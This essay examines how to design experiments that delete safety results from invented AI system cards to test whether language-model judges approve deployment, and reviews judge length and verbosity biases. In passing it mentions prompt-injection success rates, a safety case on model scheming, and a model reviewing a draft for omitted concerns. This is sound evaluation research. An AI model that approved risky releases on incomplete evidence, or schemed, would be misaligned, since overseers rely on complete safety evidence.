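# Confounds from removing evidence in synthetic AI safety documents

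## What is a mock system card, and what does removing evidence from it test?

A system card is a report an AI developer publishes describing what one of its models can do, how the developer tested it for safety, and what safeguards surround it. A mock system card is one that a researcher invents for an experiment, controlling everything in it. The researcher gives the mock card to a language model, asks whether the developer should release the system, then deletes one safety result and asks again. If the model approves just as readily without the result, it may be willing to approve a risky release on incomplete evidence. If it becomes more hesitant, the cause is harder to identify. The model may be responding to the missing result or to something else that the deletion changed. The edited card is also shorter and less detailed, and it may differ in tone or refer to a section that no longer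 exists.

### What real system cards are for

Developers write the system cards for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages and covers chemical and biological weapons risk, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, signs of misalignment and ordinary capability benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute ran some.

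System cards now have a legal role in California. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer of a new frontier model to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists the required contents, including the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. A developer can meet the requirement by putting this information in a system card, according to *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary of the statute by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

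The decision at stake is whether to release the model, though most readers see a published card only after the developer has decided. Even specialists can struggle to tell how much a safety document influenced that decision. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden goals. They could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

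An experiment that asks a language model to approve or refuse is closer to the internal review of a draft than to public reading. Anthropic has tried roughly this kind of review. It gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 card and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft left out important concerns. Mythos 5 flagged two main shortfalls, one of which was that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. Mythos 5 could compare the draft with internal records, whereas a model that gets only the card has to notice a gap from the card itself.

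Researchers have also used language models for related tasks. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), three models label each subsection of an AI model's documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, by majority vote. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about automatically reviewing assurance cases, the structured arguments that engineers write to show that a system is safe.

Real system cards also have gaps. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google mentioned tests in its Gemini 3 Pro card without giving the results, and that Anthropic did the same in several places in its much longer Opus 4.5 card. Other gaps have innocent explanations. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it may skip some laborious studies for models that do not push the capability frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. A reader who rejected every release whose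 card had something missing would presumably reject many safe ones.

### Why researchers would invent one

A real card is hard to use in a deletion experiment because its results appear in several places and depend on one another. In the Opus 5 card, for example, Anthropic gives a table of attacks that try to hijack the model through hidden instructions while it works on code. With extended thinking on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without additional safeguards, and 0.18% succeeded when Anthropic turned on detectors for such instructions. The executive summary states the finding more generally, as a large gain in robustness over the previous model, so deleting only the table would leave that conclusion in the card.

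Overall risk judgements also depend on evidence. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A single word in a summary can therefore depend on evidence in another publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low" and refers the reader to a separate risk report for the basis.

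An evidence component is one safety result together with every passage that reports, summarises or relies on it, so removing one usually means removing more than a section. A researcher who writes a mock card can keep a list of these passages, but has to search for them in a real card and may miss some.

Because the system in a mock card does not exist, the judge also cannot recall its test results, although it can still guess what such results usually look like. A language model may know a real system's results from its training data and could use them even after they are deleted from the card. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test that withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and left only items that belonged to other claims. The smaller of two judge models still returned a definite verdict on 43 of the claims, and 27 of those verdicts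 matched the reference answer. Some of the matches could be lucky guesses and others recall, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

### The basic experiment

The judge is the language model that reads the document and gives a verdict or score. Each version of the document is an arm of the experiment. The simplest design has two arms, the complete card and the same card with one evidence component removed. The judge can give different answers to the same document, so the researcher runs each arm many times and records the approval rate, the share of runs in which the judge approves deployment. The effect of the removal is the difference between the two rates.

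Detecting a drop in approval can take hundreds of runs per card. Suppose the judge approves the complete card in 80 of 100 runs and the cut card in 70 of 100. The drop is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 6 points. The 95% interval is roughly −2 to 22 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With 400 runs per card and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 4 to 16 points, which excludes zero.

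More runs help to settle whether the rates differ, but not why. A confound is something that changes along with the evidence and could itself change the verdict. If the judge favours longer documents, approval will fall after a deletion even if the judge ignored the deleted result, and ten thousand runs would only measure the effect of length more precisely. A confound can also hide a real effect. A judge that prefers short documents might penalise the gap and reward the brevity equally, leaving the two rates level. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the judge ignores missing evidence.

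### A running example

In an invented example, a researcher writes a 6,000-word mock card for a fictional chat assistant. The card has five evidence components: a test of biological weapons knowledge, a test of hacking ability, a test of how often the assistant refuses harmful requests, an audit for deceptive behaviour, and a red-team test of a safeguard, in which people attack the filter that is supposed to block dangerous answers. The card also has a 600-word section on intended uses, such as customer support and translation, written to have no bearing on safety.

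The researcher decides to remove the red-team test. Its result favours release (the filter stopped 194 of 200 attacks), so a judge that gives the test any weight should approve less often without it. The test appears in seven passages.

| Place in the mock card | Material that belongs to the red-team test |
|---|---|
| Its own section | 600 words, including a table of results |
| Executive summary | Two sentences |
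| Other sections | Three cross-references |
| Closing risk judgement | One line |

The main section alone is a tenth of the card. The intended-uses section is deliberately the same length, so deleting it instead gives some idea of the effect of a 600-word cut by itself. This only works if the section is irrelevant, and in a real card it might not be, because an assistant meant for hospital triage carries different risks from one meant for translating menus.

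### How much direct evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes parts of a mock system card and measures approval. Eight searches of the arXiv preprint server found none, but they did not cover blogs, forums or the wider web, where an informal attempt could exist.

A few experiments share part of this design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests LLM judges on clinical notes with facts deleted. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) includes a conversation that ends with the question of whether a company should let a language model control safety-critical infrastructure, but the experimenters vary misleading documents and don't remove any safety results.

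*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) is the closest match. It introduces a set of test scenarios called SAFE, each of which puts a model in a professional role, such as a clinical director responsible for deploying an emergency triage assistant. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The model can inspect a safety report first or deploy at once without it. If it inspects the report, it receives a finding and chooses to halt, proceed, or proceed with a partial fix.

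Tafveez varied five things:

- the field of work (five fields);
- the stated probability that inspection would reveal a problem (10%, 40% or 70%);
- the severity of such problems (four levels, from negligible to high);
- the cost of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a warning that the request may trigger a mandatory review and cancellation);
- the presentation of the evidence (a report on offer, a report that may exist somewhere in the records, or a mass of background records).

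The combinations make 900 scenarios. Four models completed each scenario five times, making 18,000 decisions about whether to look. The first three columns of figures below cover scenarios where a report was available. The last column comes from a separate run on 50 selected scenarios, where the evidence was background records.

| Model | Inspection rate | Negligible to high severity | 10% to 70% stated probability | Free to 60-point cost |
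|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% | 100% to 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% | 100% to 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% | 100% to 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout | 100% to 72% |

The models' choices depended heavily on severity and the inspection fee, but little on the stated probability of a problem. How strange that is depends on how often a problem leads to a failed launch, which the prompts don't specify. If every problem did, inspecting and halting when necessary would be worth 150*p* − *c* points more than skipping inspection, where *p* is the probability of a problem and *c* is the inspection fee. Before the fee, that is 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%, so a model maximizing points would accept a 30-point fee at 70% but not at 10%. For negligible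 problems, which by design affect no users, inspecting gains nothing at any probability. The averages include those cases, so some of the apparent indifference to probability may be reasonable.

In one follow-up test, Tafveez took scenarios in which a model had declined to look through background records and reworded the prompt to mention a named report that might exist. Between 48% and 80% of the decisions flipped to inspection, depending on the model, although the new wording carried no information about how likely or serious a problem was. The models' explanations acknowledged the change in only 20% to 68% of cases. The flip rates overstate the general effect, because Tafveez had picked the 25 cases per model from those where the model inspected less under the vaguer wording. Across the full set of scenarios, 74% to 97% of matched decisions stayed the same when the presentation changed.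 Even so, a researcher who deletes a section and then reads the judge's stated reasons could easily miss what changed the verdict.

Tafveez acknowledges that SAFE has its own confounds. The high-severity finding is a bias against a protected group, while the lower-severity findings mostly describe lost accuracy, so the kind of harm changes along with its severity. He also had to reword the statements of probability and severity because he switched from a named report to background records.

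A high inspection rate does not necessarily mean that a model judges carefully. Opus 4.8 inspected most often but was the least likely to halt after inspecting, doing so in 53% of inspected cases against 74% for Sonnet 4.6. Tafveez concludes that seeking evidence and responding to it are separate traits. Opus 4.8 did halt in every case that called for halting, but it also inspected many scenarios where the finding turned out to be negligible, which may explain part of the difference. The four models are also no longer recent. By November 2026, Mowshowitz was discussing GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in *AI #195*.

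The larger difference between SAFE and a deletion experiment is what the model is told. Tafveez varied access to evidence and did not alter the contents of a safety document. His prompts tell the model that there is, or may be, something to inspect, and state the price of inspecting it. A judge given a system card with evidence removed is not offered anything to inspect and, unless the researcher marks the gap, has no sign that a test took place. Tafveez notes that SAFE "does not test whether they autonomously recognize missing information", so its inspection rates can't be used to estimate how often a judge would notice that the red-team test was missing.

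## What else changes when one result is deleted?

Deleting the red-team test from the invented card removes more than the result that 194 of 200 attacks were stopped. It also removes a heading, a table, many of the card's numbers, and any stated limits of the test. Less visibly, a reader who finds no red-team test may form a lower opinion of the developer and then trust the four remaining results less.

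### Length, detail, tone and layout

The six shorter passages about the test might add 90 words to its 600-word section, so removing the whole component would shorten the card by 11.5%. Deleting a result from a real card can shorten it far less. One result in Anthropic's Opus 5 card has a section of only about 175 words, and deleting it would hardly change the card's length. The length problem therefore arises partly because mock cards are short. A researcher could write a longer mock card, but the extra material might itself sway the judge.

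Deleting a test section can reduce a document's detail more than its length, because these sections contain many figures, sample sizes and named methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It lists what a good evaluation report should contain. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Red-teaming works differently, but much of the checklist still applies. The table applies the checklist to the running example, with some invented details added.

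| Group in STREAM | What a report should give | In the red-team section |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, results that would confirm or rule it out, a sample item | Weapons advice getting past the filter; a pass mark of 95%; one sample attack |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of items, scoring, graders | 200 attacks; two experts grade each one |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, techniques | The release version with its filter on |
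| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, other conditions | 97% stopped, 95% interval about 94% to 99% |
| Baseline | A human or other comparison | An older filter stopped 171 of 200 |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, disagreements | The closing risk judgement |

The first five groups contain up to 18 questions about a single evaluation, and deleting the evaluation removes the answers too. The interpretation group has five more questions, which a developer may answer once for several evaluations together. Those answers can remain after the deletion, including a conclusion based on the deleted result. If details could help someone misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report, so there may also be an outside statement to remove.

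The amount of detail lost depends heavily on which result the researcher deletes. McCaslin and colleagues complain that many real reports omit basic facts about method. In the Opus 5 card, the section on election integrity gives the number of test prompts (300 harmful and 300 harmless), describes 120 simulated conversations, and reports 27 percentages in two tables. The 175-word section gives no measurements. A judge biased toward numbers would react differently to these two deletions even if it rated both results equally important.

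Deleting a result can shift the card's tone in either direction. Suppose the red-team section includes the caveat that the attackers had only two days. Deleting the section removes that caveat, so the rest of the card sounds more confident. But it also removes the card's most favorable result on misuse, so the rest may sound less reassuring.

Deleting one section of the Opus 5 card, for example, would make it sound more confident. Anthropic writes in the executive summary that the model's hacking ability falls short of Mythos 5's, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in its own section that the two performed similarly on its tests. Deleting the institute's section would remove the card's main evidence against Anthropic's claim, along with the institute's warning that its simulated networks had no active defenders.

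Something similar could happen with election integrity. According to the executive summary, Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the tables, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91% of simulated conversations on Anthropic's consumer site, compared with 93% for Opus 4.8. Through the programming interface, the figures were 91% and 90%. The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the tables show no clear difference, though the summary also draws on ambiguous test cases that they leave out. If a researcher deleted the election integrity section but forgot the summary, the claim of improvement would remain without the figures that temper it.

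Deleting a result also changes the layout by removing one heading and one table. If the mock card numbers its tables consecutively, deleting Table 3 makes the numbering jump from 2 to 4. Anthropic labels each table by its section, which avoids this problem but leaves a gap in the section numbers.

### One result traced through a real card

The 175-word section in the Opus 5 card is about whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the company's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic says its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. That finding, or a statement that depends on it, appears in seven places in the first half of the card.

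| Place in the Opus 5 card | Form the result takes |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | The model does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| Table of contents | The title of section 2.3.4 |
| 2.1.3.2, summary of autonomy risks | One of two grounds for the verdict |
| 2.3.1.1, changes since the last risk report | The same sentence again |
| 2.3.2, reasoning | One of two ways of assessing the pace, with a pointer to 2.3.4 |
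| 2.3.4, internal measures | The result itself |
| 2.3.6, conclusion | Part of one of two findings behind the verdict |

A researcher who deleted only section 2.3.4 would leave six passages behind. Searching for the section number would find two of them, and searching for "2×" would find three. The second search would miss section 2.3.4 itself, because Anthropic writes "doubling" there.

Removing the right sentences still leaves traces in the surrounding text. Anthropic's phrases "two grounds", "two ways" and "two findings" would all need rewriting. Renumbering can also misdirect cross-references. If section 2.3.5 becomes 2.3.4, the pointer in the reasoning section leads to automated research tasks, which Anthropic says its verdict no longer relies on.

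Deleting the internal measures also changes the significance of the remaining evidence about the pace of progress, because only a combined benchmark score is left. Opus 5 lies above the historical trend on that score, but Anthropic calls the picture inconclusive and doesn't read it as a further acceleration. A judge that became more cautious after the deletion would have a good reason to.

Another verdict in the card depends even more on a single passage. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless ranks it below Mythos 5 and concludes that it falls short of the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. It bases this on weaknesses in how Opus 5 works, which it illustrates with a protein-design exercise. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one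 run and none in another.

Three earlier sections refer to this passage a total of four times. In one of them, Anthropic uses the ranking to explain why it ran no expert red-teaming or studies with human participants. Deleting the passage would therefore weaken the verdict and remove the justification for not running those tests.

Stray references can have causes other than deletion. When Mythos 5 reviewed the Opus 5 draft, it also flagged a few inconsistencies between the summary and the sections underneath, and Anthropic revised the text. A judge that finds a stray reference in a mock card could reasonably attribute it to hasty editing.

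### Readers infer what the text leaves unstated

Even a perfectly clean deletion can change what a reader believes about the rest of the document. Political scientists have met this problem in surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one fact. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the missing assumption a name and a formal definition. Let *Z* be the version of the text that a respondent reads, and let *B* be the respondent's beliefs about the background features of the situation. Two versions are information equivalent if, for every respondent *i*,

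*Bᵢ*(*Z* = 1) = *Bᵢ*(*Z* = 0).

Information equivalence means that switching versions may change beliefs about the fact under study, but not about anything in the background. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the groups comparable before they read, and the unwanted beliefs form during reading. The difference between the groups is still a valid estimate of the effect of changing the text. But if information equivalence fails, it may differ in size, or even in sign, from the effect of the fact the researcher wanted to study.

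Their main example is a survey of 3,080 Americans that they ran in July 2015 to test whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. Respondents read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it wasn't. All then said whether they would support using military force against it.

Dafoe and colleagues checked for unwanted inferences with placebo tests, which are questions that both groups should answer the same way. They asked about ten features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and alliance with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to treat these features as results of democracy. With the basic text, the groups differed significantly on all ten. Respondents who read about a democracy were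 more likely to picture a rich, white, Christian country that traded with the United States. People had evidently filled in the gaps from what democracies are usually like.

They then tried three remedies:

- Asking respondents to treat the situation as general, and not about any specific country, made little difference.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but almost never eliminated them. Large differences remained on region, wealth, religion, race and oil.
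- Giving the country's form of government an accidental cause worked best. In this version an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survives, and democracy with him, or dies, and the army takes over. Most of the differences shrank considerably, even on features that the previous remedy had stated outright.

The assassination story has its own weaknesses. It applies only to countries where a single assassination could end democracy, and readers might feel sympathy for a president who survives. A similar design did less well in a study of workplace childcare, where a lottery decided whether an employee got a free place. The lottery reduced the unwanted differences but didn't remove them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that losers may have assumed the firm offered only a few places.

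The main result held despite the unwanted inferences. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions of the story, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination version. A failed placebo test is a reason to doubt an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, or whether it is too high or too low.

### Language models fill in gaps too

Gui and Toubia (2023) make the parallel argument for language models in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. In a 2025 revision, they had GPT-4o mini play a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They asked the model to fill in facts the prompt didn't give. At higher prices, the model gave higher figures for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product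 expired. Each of these increases would make a high price more acceptable.

In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, people bought less as prices rose. The model's simulated shoppers bought more at first as prices rose and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. The invented background facts may explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't prove it, since a weak model could produce a strange demand curve for other reasons.

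Adding details to the prompt helped only up to a point. Describing the shopper's age, income and so on brought the model's answers closer to the survey. But when Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost the same or less, and never otherwise. In another test, the errors shrank and then grew as they raised the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30. They attribute this to the model giving too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

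Adding a line about the developer's excellent record, to keep the judge from inferring carelessness, could also introduce a confound. The line might prevent that inference but give the developer's record far more weight in the verdict.

Telling the model that the price was random worked better. Errors fell for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 0.532 to 0.397. This comparison is also confounded, because the new prompt changed the model's assigned role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Part of the gain could come from that change.

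A judge of a system card gives its own verdict and doesn't have to imitate anyone, so these numbers don't transfer. The problem of unstated facts probably does apply, because the judge has to form an impression of the invented developer from the text alone. In another survey, Dafoe and colleagues found that identifying an unnamed country as Iran reduced the unwanted inferences but didn't eliminate them. Naming a real AI developer might help in the same way, but the judge might then recall real test results.

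### What a missing test may suggest

The judge might take the missing red-team test to mean that the developer is careless, that the card is an unfinished draft, or that the filter failed and the developer hid the result. Carelessness would cast doubt on all five components, including those whose text hasn't changed. If the card is a draft, the judge might ask for the final version. A hidden failure would mainly be evidence against the filter, though it would also be a reason to doubt the developer's honesty.

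It can be rational to suspect a hidden failure. Suppose that one filter in ten fails its red-team test, and that developers leave out half of the failures but only 5% of the passes. Then 5% of all cards omit a failure and 4.5% omit a pass, so a judge who finds no result should put the chance of failure at about 53%. If developers left out passes and failures at the same rate, the chance would stay at 10%. The same deletion could therefore justify alarm or no reaction, depending on how often the judge believes developers omit each kind of result.

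Real developers often explain why results are missing. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it dropped one hacking benchmark because the best models now score close to the maximum, and that it will report results from a public bug bounty once the bounty is running. A judge that has seen many such explanations may find an unexplained omission more suspicious, or may assume it has an innocent reason.

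Placebo questions could reveal some of these changes. The researcher could ask judges in both arms how experienced the developer seems, whether the card looks finished, and how convincing they find the biological weapons test. The text of that test is identical in both cards, so a lower rating after the deletion would suggest that doubts about the developer had affected how judges saw the test. Asking these questions in separate runs would be safer, because they might affect the verdict.

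The researcher could also borrow the idea of an accidental cause by adding a note that one of the five results was chosen at random for removal. If the judge believed the note, it would have no reason to suspect a hidden failure. But the judge would also learn from the note that a result is missing, so this version couldn't test whether the judge notices a gap on its own.

### Which side effects are confounds?

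Whether a judge's suspicions about the developer are a confound depends on the researcher's question. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015), in *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, an earlier draft of their paper, distinguish the effect of a feature from the effect of presenting it. If the researcher wants to know how readily the judge approves cards that lack a red-team test, its suspicions are part of the answer, because a real omission would provoke them too. They are a confound if the researcher wants to know how much weight the judge gives to the result of 194 out of 200.

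Length and layout can change while the evidence stays the same. The researcher can cut the red-team section to 300 words, or turn its table into a paragraph, and still report that the filter stopped 194 attacks. Length and layout are therefore confounds for both questions. So are gaps in the numbering and pointers to a missing section, which come from the editing. A leftover summary sentence is a different kind of mistake, because it leaves part of the evidence in the card.

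Specificity is harder to separate from the evidence. The researcher can keep the result and make it vaguer, for instance by writing that the filter stopped nearly all attacks, but can't delete the result and keep its detail, because "194 of 200" is both. Keeping only the statement that testers made 200 attacks would preserve one number, but it would also show the judge that a test took place and that its outcome is missing. Any real removal of evidence therefore removes some detail too. Comparing the original with the vaguer version can help show how much precision affects the judge, but subtracting that difference from the effect of deletion wouldn't isolate the effect of the result.

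Deleting a result can also change the document's tone, and only some of that change is avoidable. A caveat that the attackers had only two days has to be deleted with the red-team test it describes. A general warning that all five tests are short could appear anywhere, so if it is in the red-team section, the researcher can avoid a confound by moving it to the introduction before the experiment starts.

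The closing risk judgement is the hardest passage to edit. Suppose it says that misuse risk is low because the filter held. Deleting the whole line leaves the card with no conclusion about misuse. Keeping only "misuse risk is low" leaves an unsupported verdict that the judge might adopt. Changing "low" to "moderate" attributes a new, less favourable statement to the developer, and that alone could reduce approval. The researcher could replace the overall verdict with a separate conclusion for each component, and delete that conclusion along with the component. The mock card would then be easier to edit but less realistic, because the developer of a real one has to weigh the results together.

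## How do language-model judges respond to length, wordiness, detail and tone?

Deleting the red-team test also changes a document's length, detail, tone and layout, and each of these changes could sway a judge. Researchers have measured these effects mostly in judges that compare two short chatbot answers. Some judges strongly favour the longer, more detailed or more heavily formatted answer, while others show little preference. The same judge's preference can also vary with the prompt and with how researchers measure the bias.

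### Early reports and length control

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because it is longer (or shorter). Verbosity bias is the narrower tendency to favour a longer text even when the extra words add no content, though many researchers use the term for both.

The first reports of verbosity bias in language-model judges date from 2023. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues found it when they introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions on which judges compare chatbots' answers. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of comparable quality, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026).

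Developers could exploit this preference to climb a ranking. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied an automatic ranking in which each chatbot answers the same 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

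The baseline model's win rate against itself is 50%. That fell to 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told the model to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Asking for detail also raised the chatbot Claude 2.1's win rate from about 16%, level with an older version of GPT-4, to 24.4%.

They then estimated what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They modelled the judge's preference as

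P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψγ).

The first term, θ, is the chatbot's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second term, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. In the third, γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty changes the chatbot's chances. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability.

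When two answers are equally good, the first and third terms are zero. If φ were 0.8, the judge would then prefer an answer longer by one standard deviation about 65% of the time. Doubling the length difference would raise this only to 68%, because the tanh function flattens out. Setting the length term to zero would return it to 50%. Dubois and colleagues fitted the equation to the judge's actual verdicts, set the length term to zero, and averaged the results over all the instructions.

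After this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, standard and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference that size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

The correction wouldn't work for a simple deletion experiment with two arms. Dubois and colleagues had answers of many different lengths from more than 120 chatbots, but here the complete card always has 6,000 words and the cut card always has 5,310. Length and evidence change together in every run, so no regression can estimate how much each contributed to the drop in approval.

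Dubois and colleagues guarded against a milder version of this problem. A developer could shorten a chatbot's weak answers, and the regression would then attribute the poor results to length. They added a small penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the chatbot first and to length only afterwards. In a deletion experiment, a similar rule would attribute the whole drop to the missing evidence by assumption.

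### Length or information?

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily making a mistake. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. They assume the judge responds to the sum of the two.

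In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions in different ways and also judged the answers. One version gave the same answer three times over, which added length but no information. It won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did much worse than the originals. Fuller answers that stayed relevant won about 66% of the time. This judge therefore seems to have rewarded length mainly when the extra words added relevant information.

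Hu and colleagues then built AdapAlpaca, which matches answers by length before the judge sees them. Its five sets of reference answers each cover a 200-word range, from 0 to 1,000 words, so a 350-word answer is compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words. Human raters also compared some of the same answers. The table gives the win rates of three versions of GPT-4's answers, first against AlpacaEval's usual reference and then against one of similar length.

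| Version of the answers | Humans | Judge | Judge with Dubois's correction | Humans, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The human raters disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did. With matched lengths, the judge came within about one percentage point of the humans on all three versions.

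Hu and colleagues treat the large gaps between the first and third columns of figures as evidence against Dubois's method. That comparison is a little unfair, because the human raters in the first column saw answers of unequal length, while the correction is supposed to estimate preferences at equal length. The gaps shrink from 24, 7 and 17 points to about 6, 2 and 10 when the comparison is with humans who saw answers of matched length. The correction still does worse than matching. But matching requires someone to write a reference answer to a set length, and shortening or lengthening it to fit may change its quality.

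Length can also exaggerate a real improvement. Hu and colleagues compared versions of the chatbot TÜLU 2 before and after training on human preferences, which also made its answers longer. The training raised the largest version's win rate on AlpacaEval by 8.3 points, but by 7.0 points when lengths were matched.

If Hu and colleagues are right, part of the apparent length bias is a response to content, and only the rest is a confound in a deletion experiment.

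### Padded answers, truncated answers and formatting

Padding an answer while keeping its content the same isolates wordiness more directly. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. A language model wrote a base answer to each question and an expanded version meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. Five judges then chose between the two or declared a tie.

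Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer answer in 72% of pairs and the shorter one in 28% scores +0.44.

With only 50 pairs, chance could account for some of the scores. Without ties, a score of *x* has a standard error of √((1 − *x*²)/50). Near zero, this is about 0.14, so the 95% margin is about ±0.28. Soumik's tables give no intervals for the bias scores, so the intervals below come from this formula. Ties would make them narrower.

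| Judge | Length bias | Rough 95% interval | Length bias with step-by-step reasoning | Markdown bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.19 to 0.69 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.03 to 0.51 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.32 to 0.24 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.40 to 0.16 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

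Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did too. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no bias, so Soumik's description of Claude as preferring concise answers goes further than the data support. Showing that a score of −0.12 differs from zero would take about 260 pairs. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is too large to attribute to chance, so judges do seem to differ.

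The prompt may also matter. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before choosing, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.30 and Claude's by 0.18. A researcher who measured length bias with a one-line prompt and then ran the approval test with a longer one could correct for the wrong amount of bias.

Soumik's paper still lists among its main claims that all five judges prefer shorter answers, which contradicts the revised results in its table. The original analysis scored preferences by the answer's position on the page, assuming that the expanded answer always came first and was always longer. But 16 of the 50 expanded answers were shorter than the originals. The revised analysis keeps those pairs and counts whichever answer is really longer, so in about a third of the pairs the longer answer is the original rather than the padded one.

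Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which one answer was a truncated copy of the other. The full answers averaged 485 words, and the truncated copies ended after about 40% of the text. The judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. A judge that favored longer answers regardless of content would also pass this test, so the result is most informative for Claude and GPT-4o, which showed no clear preference for longer answers in the padding test. Claude chose the full answer in all 25 pairs and GPT-4o in 24. The judges in this test saw both versions, but in an approval test they would see only the truncated one.

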